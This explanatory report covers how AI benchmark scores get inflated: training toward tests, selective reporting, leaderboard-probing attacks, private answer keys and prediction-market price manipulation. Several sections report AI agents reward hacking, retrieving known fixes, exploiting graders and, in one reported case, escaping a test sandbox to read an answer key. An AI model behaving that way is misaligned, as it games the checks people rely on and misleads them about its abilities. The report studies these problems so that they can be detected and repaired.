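A company can also train a model on questions that resemble those on a test without using the actual questions, a practice known as benchmaxxing. This is harder to condemn than contamination, because practicing a type of task can teach a useful skill. Benchmaxxing becomes misleading when the skill doesn't extend beyond the test.

MaxxBench checks for this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared models' scores on the two versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder. Testing a model that had never been trained for DeepSWE would help show how much.

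Kimi K3.1 also seems to have learned some of the rules used to grade Terminal-Bench, another test for AI agents. An audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that it stated rules that appear only in the hidden checks in 23% of its attempts, while the earlier Kimi K3 never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 in 1 of 63. In a separate test, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden checks required for a four-part chorale. This isn't conclusive, because it could have known typical ranges from music textbooks. But Schaeffer and Räuker also edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule, which is much harder to explain unless it had already learned that rule.

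Banning companies from preparing models for a test would be difficult, since outsiders can't see how the models are trained. Under a proposal called tune before test, whoever runs the leaderboard instead trains every submitted model on the same practice examples before scoring it. Extra practice helps less once a model has already had a lot, so a company gains little from preparing its model in advance.

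Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyze the proposal as a game. Each developer has a model of a certain underlying quality and decides how much effort to spend on training it for the test. More quality or more effort gives a higher score, and

payoff = reward for the model's rank − cost of the effort

The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. They prove that in the only possible equilibrium, no developer trains for the test and the models rank in order of quality. This equilibrium exists only if, for every developer, the extra reward for overtaking the next model up is no greater than the effort required. Otherwise, the game has no equilibrium.

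Suppose that first place is worth $100,000 more than second, and that the developer of the weaker model, B, can overtake the stronger model, A, by spending $20,000 on training for the test. If neither developer has done so, B's will spend the money. A's developer can then regain first place by spending a little, and B's will respond. Once catching up would cost B's developer more than $100,000, it is better off giving up. A's developer then has no reason to keep spending either, but if it stops, B can overtake for $20,000 again. Chen and colleagues argue that real leaderboards encourage this kind of arms race, especially when scores are close together.

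Tune before test can stop the race by increasing the training a model needs to overtake another. Chen and colleagues trained five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes for Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. With no shared preparation, one of the models could overtake the next with 18 extra training steps. After 3,000 shared steps, overtaking would take at least 384,668 extra steps.

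The second number is an extrapolation from curves fitted to only 3,000 steps of training. The five models also differed greatly in size, while the leading models on a real leaderboard may be almost equal, which would make overtaking much easier. The proof assumes that scores contain no random error and that developers know how good their rivals' models are.

The method is also hard to apply in practice, because many important tests now come without practice examples and companies with closed models would have to let someone else train their models. Chen and colleagues add that the method costs more to run and may partly measure how quickly a model learns rather than what it can already do.

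### Finding the answer or fooling the grader

Agents, AI systems that can run programs and use tools, can cheat during the test itself. They may find the answer in the files they receive or on the web, or interfere with the program that grades them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Models can discover these shortcuts on their own, without any dishonesty by the company that built them.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor to look for such weaknesses in ten popular tests of AI agents. It found 219 flaws, such as graders that trusted information the agent could alter. On nine of the ten tests, it got a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks. These results show that the tests were poorly protected, but not how often ordinary models exploit the flaws.

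Other audits examined what models did during tests. In 2025 the research group METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of runs by OpenAI's o3 on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, so the rate depends heavily on the opportunities a test offers. In August 2026, The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* described a model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and read the answer key.

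The largest of these audits, Scale AI's *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), used AI judges to examine 3,810 passing runs on five tests. The worst results were on SWE-Bench Pro, Scale's own test. For each company, the researchers looked only at tasks that all the models in the comparison had passed, and counted a task if the model cheated in at least one passing run.

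| Model | Tasks with confirmed cheating on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The sharp fall in the newest models may mean they are less inclined to look for answers. But the test setups also differed in whether agents could reach the web or the project's later history, so Luo and colleagues don't credit the improvement to better behavior. The AI judges they used seem fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 39 runs by hand, and the AI judges matched them on all 31 runs where the two agreed.

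A high rate of cheating may not mean that a score is badly inflated, because the model might have solved the task anyway. Jain, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor, tested this in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An audit of 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor cut off access to the web and the project's history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

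Opus 4.8 had retrieved the answers behind about 55 points of its original score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model lost access to them. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. A personal blog post, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), reports a drop similar to Composer's, 21.5 points, for GLM-5.2 on a version of the test that blocks such shortcuts.

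The people who run these tests have responded by repairing them. SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later project history from its files, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks were revised for version 2.1. After Wang and colleagues ran several rounds of automated repairs, fewer than 10% of the tasks in four of the tests they had audited could still be cheated.

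Repairs can fail, however. Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a protected answer, but then found that an agent could read another copy. They now run new attempts after each repair to check that agents can't find another route and that the task is still solvable.

SWE-Bench Pro lost much of its standing within a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis removed it after finding that models copied solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of the benchmark, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Scale released a revised version with 642 checked tasks in September, according to the software vendor Morph.

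### Choosing which scores to publish

Even when a test is sound, a company can make its model look better by choosing which results to publish. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that most scores for leading models come from the companies themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks or months later.

The simplest trick is to run a test several times and report the best result. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 of them and always gets the same result on the others. Its score will typically vary by about one percentage point from run to run, and the best of five runs will on average be 1.2 points above its true average. On an 89-task test with the same share of uncertain tasks, the gain is 2.8 points.

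The top score on a leaderboard can be inflated even if every company reports a single honest run, because the model in first place was probably lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that halving this effect takes about four times as many tasks, since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

Test settings can affect a model's score more than luck does. A company can give its model more time to reason, better tools or a faster computer. *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log, cites Anthropic research in which changing only the size of the computer moved SWE-bench scores by six points.

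In February 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers reran current models, giving each the same simple tools. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they didn't come from the AI companies themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, about four points below the 80.9% that Anthropic had published. Anthropic may have used tools better suited to its model, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic was dishonest.

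Independent results can also be higher than a company's own. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro was 69.2%, but Cursor measured 87.1% in its normal setup and 73.0% with the answers blocked. According to a vendor page copied by Wombatech, companies' figures can be 10 to 30 points above those on Scale's standardized leaderboard. But the page's main example compares Opus 4.8 with the older Opus 4.6, so part of the gap is a real difference between the models.

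Leaving out entire tests is the hardest kind of selection to measure, because outsiders don't know which results a company left unpublished. A company may drop a test because the test is flawed, because its model did badly, or both. The solution is for someone else to run the same tests on every model, as the nonprofit Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But the cost of testing leading models grows 3- to 18-fold each year, according to an estimate cited in *GardenBench* (2026), and one set of nine tests on nine models cost $40,000.

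### How much of the progress is real?

The evidence that scores are badly inflated is strongest for particular tests and models. ERNIE lost its lead when researchers marked the leaked answers wrong, and Composer 2.5 lost more than a quarter of its SWE-Bench Pro score when it could no longer look up fixes. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training.

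OpenAI's second audit supports the same conclusion. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although reviewers judged between 27% and 34% of the benchmark's tasks to be broken. Even a model that solved every sound task would have needed another 8 to 14 points from broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of those points could have come from lenient checks that accepted incomplete work, and others from copied answers or lucky guesses.

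Scale designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder than SWE-bench Verified, so even a model with no contamination would score lower on it. Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* therefore goes too far when it concludes from Claude Opus 4.5's scores, 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro, that half of the model's apparent skill was leakage.

Most of the progress in coding seems to remain when researchers remove the shortcuts. The best model in Scale's first SWE-Bench Pro results, from 2025, scored 23.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 64 points higher than that in Cursor's normal setup and 50 points higher with the answers blocked, so nearly four-fifths of the apparent gain remained. This estimate is rough because Scale and Cursor used different setups and Opus 4.8 could still have remembered some fixes from training. OpenAI's February audit found less evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro than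 on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

DeepSWE consists of tasks written from scratch, which agents must solve without internet access, according to the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 68% of the MaxxBench versions of those tasks, even though the changes made its preparation less useful. That is well below its original score, but a model that had only memorized solutions could not have reached 68%.

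Inflation seems to distort comparisons between models more than it distorts the overall trend, because some models benefit much more than others. Cursor listed 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related coding test. Opus 4.6 at its highest setting ranked 15th in the normal setup and would have ranked 8th with the answers blocked, although its score barely changed.

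Fresh questions can also separate models that look equal on an old test. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other in early 2026, but that the gap was nearly six points on SWE-rebench, which used bug reports from January and February of that year. The site attributes this to contamination in the older test. Part of the difference could be that the new questions were harder, since models that all score around 80% have less room to differ.

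## Held-out tests and who keeps the answers

In a held-out test, the organizers hide the questions or the answers from participants. This makes memorization much harder, but each score participants receive still reveals a little about the hidden answers. Whoever keeps the answers may also have ties to a company whose models take the test.

### How scores leak the answers

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. Participants can see the questions and submit as many sets of answers as they like, and the organizer tells them what percentage they got right each time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone who knows nothing about the subject can still get a good score:

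1. Submit 400 sets of random answers. Most will score between 49% and 51%.
2. Keep the sets that scored above 50%. There will be about 200 of them, with an average score of about 50.6%.
3. For each question, submit whichever answer is more common in those 200 sets.

The combined set should score about 57%. Each of the 200 sets is only slightly better than chance, but their errors are mostly unrelated, so a majority vote among them does much better than any one of them. Blum and Hardt prove that the advantage over guessing is of order √(k/n), where k is the number of random submissions and n is the number of questions. For this version of the attack, a standard approximation gives

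advantage ≈ 0.225 × √(k/n)

Doubling the advantage therefore takes four times as many submissions. The participant has learned nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions by guessing the same way. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attack strongly inflated the public score, but the expected score on the other 8,000 answers remained 50%.

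Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding is very coarse. The proof still holds when scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points on a test of 4,000 questions. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded its scores to a thousandth of a percentage point. With scores that precise, a participant could change one answer at a time, see whether the score rose or fell, and recover all 4,000 answers in about 4,000 submissions.

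A company could submit many versions of a model to a test and continue developing those that happened to score well. It could do this even on a test where random guessing would fail, such as one that asks for working code or the exact solution to a hard mathematics problem.

### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, limits what participants learn from each submission. The organizer compares the new score with the participant's previous best. If it is better by more than a set margin, the organizer reports it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the participant sees the previous best again. Someone submitting random answers can no longer find out which sets of answers scored above 50%, only which ones clearly beat their own best score, and that soon becomes rare.

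Blum and Hardt measure the largest gap between the score on display and the true accuracy of the participant's best submission so far:

- With ordinary reporting, the error can reach the order of √(k/n).
- With the Ladder, it is very likely to be at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

On a test with 4,000 questions, increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by 10 and the second by only 1.1. These formulas omit constant factors, so they show how fast the error grows but not how large it is. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log(k)/n).

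Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so a second version of the Ladder calculates it from how much the new answers differ from the previous best. If a participant changes 200 of the 4,000 answers, the margin is about 14 questions. If 110 of those changes are corrections and 90 are mistakes, the net gain is 20 questions and the organizer reports the new score. If 105 are corrections and 95 are mistakes, the net gain is 10 and the organizer reports the old score again.

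Blum and Hardt applied this version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Only a few places in the top ten changed, and none of the differences were statistically significant. The Ladder's main drawback is that honest participants don't find out about small improvements. This would be frustrating on an AI leaderboard where the leading models are less than a point apart, although differences that small are often luck.

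The method also assumes each participant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, so if someone had 30 accounts, the organizer would need about 30 times as many questions. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this assumption by applying the Ladder to each place on the leaderboard instead of to each participant.

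### Baidu's 30 accounts

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu carried out a Sybil attack on ImageNet, a leading test of image recognition, using multiple accounts to get around its limit of two submissions a week. According to an announcement by ImageNet (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 28, 2014, and May 13, 2015, about four times the number allowed. It made more than 40 of those submissions in five days in March.

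The Register (2015) reported that Baidu had claimed a record-low error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. ImageNet's organizers said Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to submit anything for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led Baidu's team, apologized for "this mistake". Baidu later dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team hadn't broken any rules.

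The extra submissions could have helped in two ways. The team could have picked the luckiest of many similar versions, which the organizers thought would give a "small but potentially significant advantage". ImageNet's test set had 100,000 images, so the best of 200 equally good versions would show an error rate about 0.18 percentage points below its true rate if the versions made unrelated mistakes. Similar versions get many of the same images wrong, which makes the gain smaller, so luck alone probably doesn't explain Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google. The team could also have used the scores to decide which methods to develop further, and outsiders can't calculate how much that helped.

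### Why reusing a test often does little harm

In practice, researchers have reused many tests for years without much apparent damage. The largest study of this, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test into a public part, which determines the scores participants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner. If participants had adapted their models to the public part, they should have done worse on the private part.

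There was little sign of this. In most of the 34 competitions judged by simple accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two percentage points in either direction. Five had larger gaps, but they also had obvious problems. For example, one had only 90 questions in its public part, and another used brain recordings from seven people. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four busiest competitions, public scores were inflated by about one point at most.

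The busiest competition had 249,344 questions in its public part and received 35,247 submissions. If the questions were yes-or-no, an attacker who made that many random submissions could have gained about 8 points. The participants evidently learned much less from their scores than such an attacker could have.

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that a participant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last is effectively following the Ladder. Another, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that participants submit similar models. Thousands of submissions that make nearly the same mistakes provide fewer chances for a lucky result than thousands of unrelated ones. Large tests also help, and Roelofs and colleagues tentatively recommend at least 10,000 examples. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical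 Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from ImageNet, where models ranked in almost the same order on new images.

These findings are reassuring about accidental overfitting, but less so about manipulation. Kaggle participants had no financial reason to inflate their public scores, because the private ones decided the prizes. AI companies, by contrast, gain attention from their published leaderboard scores. Many AI tests are also far smaller than Roelofs and colleagues recommend. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model's training settings on the test itself as common practice, and notes that earlier studies had not isolated the effect of everyone doing it.

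### Private, renewed and future questions

Organizers can avoid some of these problems by controlling who sees the questions, or by using questions that nobody can answer yet.

| Design | Example | Main protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private questions | ARC Prize's contest set | Companies can't train on the questions | Outsiders can't check them |
| Part private, part public | FrontierMath | Outsiders can inspect examples, and most questions stay unpublished | The keeper may share the private part |
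| Regularly replaced questions | LiveBench | Leaked questions soon become useless | New questions are expensive and may differ in difficulty |
| Questions about the future | ForecastBench | The answers don't exist yet | Results take time, and models can copy other forecasts |

ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, tests entries on puzzles that participants have never seen, and runs the entries without internet access so they can't send the puzzles to anyone. But companies with closed models don't hand them over for offline testing, so ARC Prize tests those models through their developers' services, using a separate "semi-private" set of puzzles.

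LiveBench takes many of its questions from recent material, such as new mathematics competitions and research papers. A model can't have memorized a question written after its training ended, but this protection lasts only until newer models train on the question. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones. Running old models on the new questions can check for this, at additional cost.

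Another approach is to use problems nobody has solved, so there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. This approach only works for problems whose solutions are easy to verify.

First Proof, a test organized by mathematicians, shows what can happen without that restriction. Its organizers posted ten problems without answers and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. AI models solved at least six, but according to Harvard FAS, some proposed solutions were almost impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped the models.

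### Copying the market on ForecastBench

ForecastBench asks AI models to predict future events. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, designed it to release new questions every two weeks and give AI teams only 24 hours to respond. Half of the questions now come from data such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. For each forecast, the organizers calculate the Brier score:

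Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A model can do well on questions taken from prediction markets just by copying the market's price. If events priced at 80% happen 80% of the time, copying that price gives an average Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

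Some models seem to have copied the market prices in their prompts. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Overall, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The organizers had supplied those prices, so using them wasn't cheating, but the model's score revealed little about its own forecasting ability.

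ForecastBench deals with the copying of market prices in two ways. It has a Baseline leaderboard for models that receive no market prices or outside tools, and a Tournament leaderboard that allows both. On the Tournament leaderboard, it adjusts the score of each market forecast for difficulty by subtracting the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster who submits that day's price therefore gets an adjusted score of zero and has to beat the market to do better.

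ForecastBench converts its results to a scale on which 100 is perfect, so this zero point isn't obvious from the published score. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who copied the price in the prompt, which was ten days old by the deadline, would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it exactly would have improved their scores.

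This affects how to read the comparison with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had outranked superforecasters on market questions for the first time. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 points and the superforecasters scored 75.6, both well above the copying score. But after Dominus corrected for having tested 527 forecasters, none had a statistically significant advantage over the market.

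The superforecasters had seen market prices too, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But they made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complained that the announcement hadn't addressed copying. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the criticism is reasonable. In April it had also pointed out, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, that developers now know what kinds of data questions to expect and can train for them.

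Removing market prices from the prompts is becoming a weaker defense because models with internet access can look them up. The organizers told Dominus that they plan to retire the Baseline leaderboard. Dominus suggests showing the copying score on the Tournament leaderboard. This would take little effort and would let readers see how much each forecaster adds to the market price.

A model that copies market prices could also copy a manipulated one. In the original design, Karger and colleagues provisionally scored forecasts on unresolved questions against the latest crowd forecast. A participant could in principle have improved its provisional score by trading to move the market toward its own forecast. They chose questions with active trading, which makes this harder, and the final score depends on the actual outcome.

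### FrontierMath and its sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, compared with 2% for earlier models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI had paid for them and had access to most of the answers.

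Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all except a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership, but not OpenAI's ownership of the problems or access to the solutions. Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

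OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to an Epoch AI reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The reply also referred to the holdout set as if it already existed, but Epoch AI later made clear that the set was still unfinished. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

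Even if OpenAI kept its promise, having the answers would have let it test as many versions of a model as it wanted and choose the best. There is no public evidence that it did so. Later results from Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, don't suggest that access gave it a large advantage. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro model solved eight problems over two runs, five of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). Training on the answers should have produced the opposite pattern, although eight problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

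Independent tests sometimes produced lower scores than OpenAI had announced. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI reported that o3-mini scored 11% in its own test. OpenAI had announced two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The higher score may have come from more computing power or better tools. OpenAI had also used a different set of problems, so the gap isn't evidence that it had trained on the answers.

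Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the problems before they took part. Its results pages now state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also disclosed that xAI had paid it to test Grok 4 in July 2025, and published the model's Tier 4 score of 2%. These disclosures help readers judge a possible conflict of interest, but OpenAI still has the answers.

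### Showing the questions to the company being tested

A test can also leak when its keeper does nothing wrong. Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so the keeper has to send the questions to the developer. The developer can then save the questions and have experts or another model solve them. A contract can forbid this, but the keeper would probably not detect a violation.

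The keeper can run an open-weight model on another company's computers instead of the developer's, but still has to trust that company. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks "for data security", according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In Epoch AI's comparison on public tests, the model did as well on Fireworks as on DeepSeek's own service. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI scored only a random sample of 100 problems from the easier tiers, instead of all 290, which made the margin of error about 1.7 times as large.

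For closed models, the safest option is to treat each question as partly exposed once the keeper has used it. The keeper could use some questions for only one round of testing, then retire them. Replacing them would take a lot of work for a test like FrontierMath, whose problems can take researchers days to solve.

### Wrong answers that outsiders can't check

Keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder to find. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them:

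| Part of FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The figures, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, cover both public and private problems. By then, companies and journalists had been citing FrontierMath scores for a year and a half. Some errors had directly lowered models' scores. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of one Tier 4 problem and gave five OpenAI entries credit for answers it had previously marked wrong.

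Tests with public questions, such as SWE-Bench Pro, also contain many errors, so secrecy wasn't the only cause. But outsiders can find and report errors in public questions, while users of a private test have to wait for its keeper to check for them.

Errors in a private answer key can occasionally help detect a leak. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, it may have had access to the key. This is stronger evidence when the wrong answer is arbitrary, such as a misprinted 12-digit number, than when it follows from a mistake the model could easily have made on its own.

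A keeper can let outsiders check some of its work without publishing the test. Suppose independent mathematicians had examined a confidential random sample of 50 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems. If they had found errors in 30%, the true rate would probably have been within about 12 percentage points of that. This would have been enough to reveal a serious problem, and only a few more people would have seen the 50 problems. Having an AI model do the review is cheaper, but if the keeper uses the model through its developer's service, the questions are exposed to another company.

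Cryptography can help detect a keeper who changes the answers after seeing the results. Before testing begins, the keeper publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the complete answer key and a secret random string. If the keeper later reveals the key and the string, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the answers haven't changed. The hash doesn't show that the answers are correct, or that the keeper hasn't given them to a sponsor.

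A model's developer and the test's keeper could run the test inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. This is meant to keep the questions from the developer and the model from the keeper. The enclave would release only the final score. Both sides would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and check the software beforehand, and the keeper would still need to limit how many times the developer could run the test.

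## Moving the price in a prediction market

Anyone with money can change the price in a prediction market. The main protection against manipulation is that other traders can profit by correcting a wrong price. How well this works depends on how much it costs to move the price and whether anyone finds it worthwhile to move it back.

### Order books

Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, which are lists of traders' offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the highest offer to buy a "yes" contract is 28 cents, and sellers are offering 500 contracts at 32 cents, 500 at 35 and 1,000 at 40. A site that displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell would show 30%.

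A manipulator could buy the cheapest 1,000 contracts for $335, which would leave 40 cents as the lowest selling price. They could then offer to buy one more contract at 39 cents. The site would now show 39.5%, although nobody has learned anything about the event. Moving the price is expensive only if there are many offers between the current price and the target.

The number of offers varies greatly between markets. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* compares two election markets on Kalshi. Raising the price of JD Vance winning the next presidential election from 30 to 33 cents would have cost a little over $30,000, while a large move in the market on Ohio's 2028 Senate race would have been quite cheap.

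The buyer spends $30,000 but would expect to lose only a small part of it. If the offers were spread evenly between 30 and 33 cents, the money would buy about 95,000 contracts at an average of 31.5 cents. If the true chance were 30%, each contract would be worth 30 cents, so the expected loss would be about $1,400.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) measured the order books of 600 Polymarket markets. When the price was between 40 and 60 cents, the typical gap between the best buying and selling prices was 4% of the price, or about two cents. For contracts below 10 cents, the gap was 18% of the price, so small probabilities on Polymarket are less precise than they look.

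### Automated market makers

Some markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets the price by a formula. Manifold's program holds a stock of "yes" contracts, y, and a stock of "no" contracts, n. In a market that opened at 50%, the price of "yes" is n / (n + y). When someone pays for "yes", the program turns each unit of currency into one "yes" and one "no" contract. It keeps the "no" contracts and gives the buyer enough "yes" contracts to return y × n to its previous value.

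If the program holds 1,000 "yes" and 1,000 "no" contracts, the price is 50%. A trader who pays 105.5 units gets 201 "yes" contracts. This leaves the program with 904.5 "yes" and 1,105.5 "no" contracts and raises the price to 55%.

The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson invented. A sponsor chooses a number b that determines how much money it takes to move the price. If the program has sold Y "yes" contracts and N "no" contracts, it calculates

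b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trade costs the difference between this amount before and after. When someone buys only "yes" contracts, N stays the same, and the cost of raising the price from p to q simplifies to

cost = b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

With b = $1,000, raising the price from 30% to 60% costs 1,000 × ln(0.7 / 0.4), or about $560. The buyer receives 1,253 contracts. If 30% was right, these are worth $376 on average, so a manipulator would lose about $184 on average by making the market show a false 60% chance.

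| Price after the push from 30% | Outlay | Expected loss if 30% was right |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | $74 | $6 |
| 45% | $241 | $47 |
| 60% | $560 | $184 |
| 90% | $1,946 | $1,033 |

All these amounts are proportional to b, so the 60% headline would cost $1,838 in a market with ten times the liquidity. The loss also grows much faster than the size of the push, so a manipulator who moves the price by only five points loses very little.

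Suppose another trader knows that 30% was right and buys "no" contracts until the price returns to that level. The trader pays $693 and receives $877 on average, for an expected profit of $184, which is also the amount the manipulator expects to lose. To push the price back up, the manipulator would have to pay another $560 and expect to lose another $184.

### Why manipulation might correct itself

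*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) builds a theory on this transfer of money. In the model, a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know exactly. If the traders know which way the manipulator is likely to push, they allow for it, and the average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it increases the profit from being well informed.

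For example, suppose it takes $100 of research to learn that an event has a 30% chance of happening. If a trader could make only $50 from the usual errors in the price, nobody will do the research. If they could make $184 from a manipulator's mistakes, somebody might, and their trading could correct the usual errors too. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, even welcomes rich manipulators with political goals for this reason.

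The theory requires other traders to suspect manipulation. If they think a large order comes from someone with private knowledge, they may follow it and push the price further in the wrong direction.

They also need money they are willing to tie up. In the example above, a trader must commit $693 to earn $184, a return of 27%. If the market settles in three years, that is about 8% a year. Reversing a smaller push, from 30% to 35%, takes $154 and earns less than $6. Unless the exchange pays interest, a trader would do better with a savings account, so small distortions in long-running markets can last even when people notice them.

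Finally, somebody has to know better than the manipulator what the price should be. This is a reasonable assumption for a market on next week's inflation figure. But even experts disagree by decades about when someone will build the first general AI system, so few people could be confident that a price of 35% should be 30%.

Even when these conditions hold, the theory concerns average accuracy. The price can still be wrong for an hour, which may be long enough for a manipulator to get a screenshot or a mention on television.

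### Racetracks, laboratories and elections

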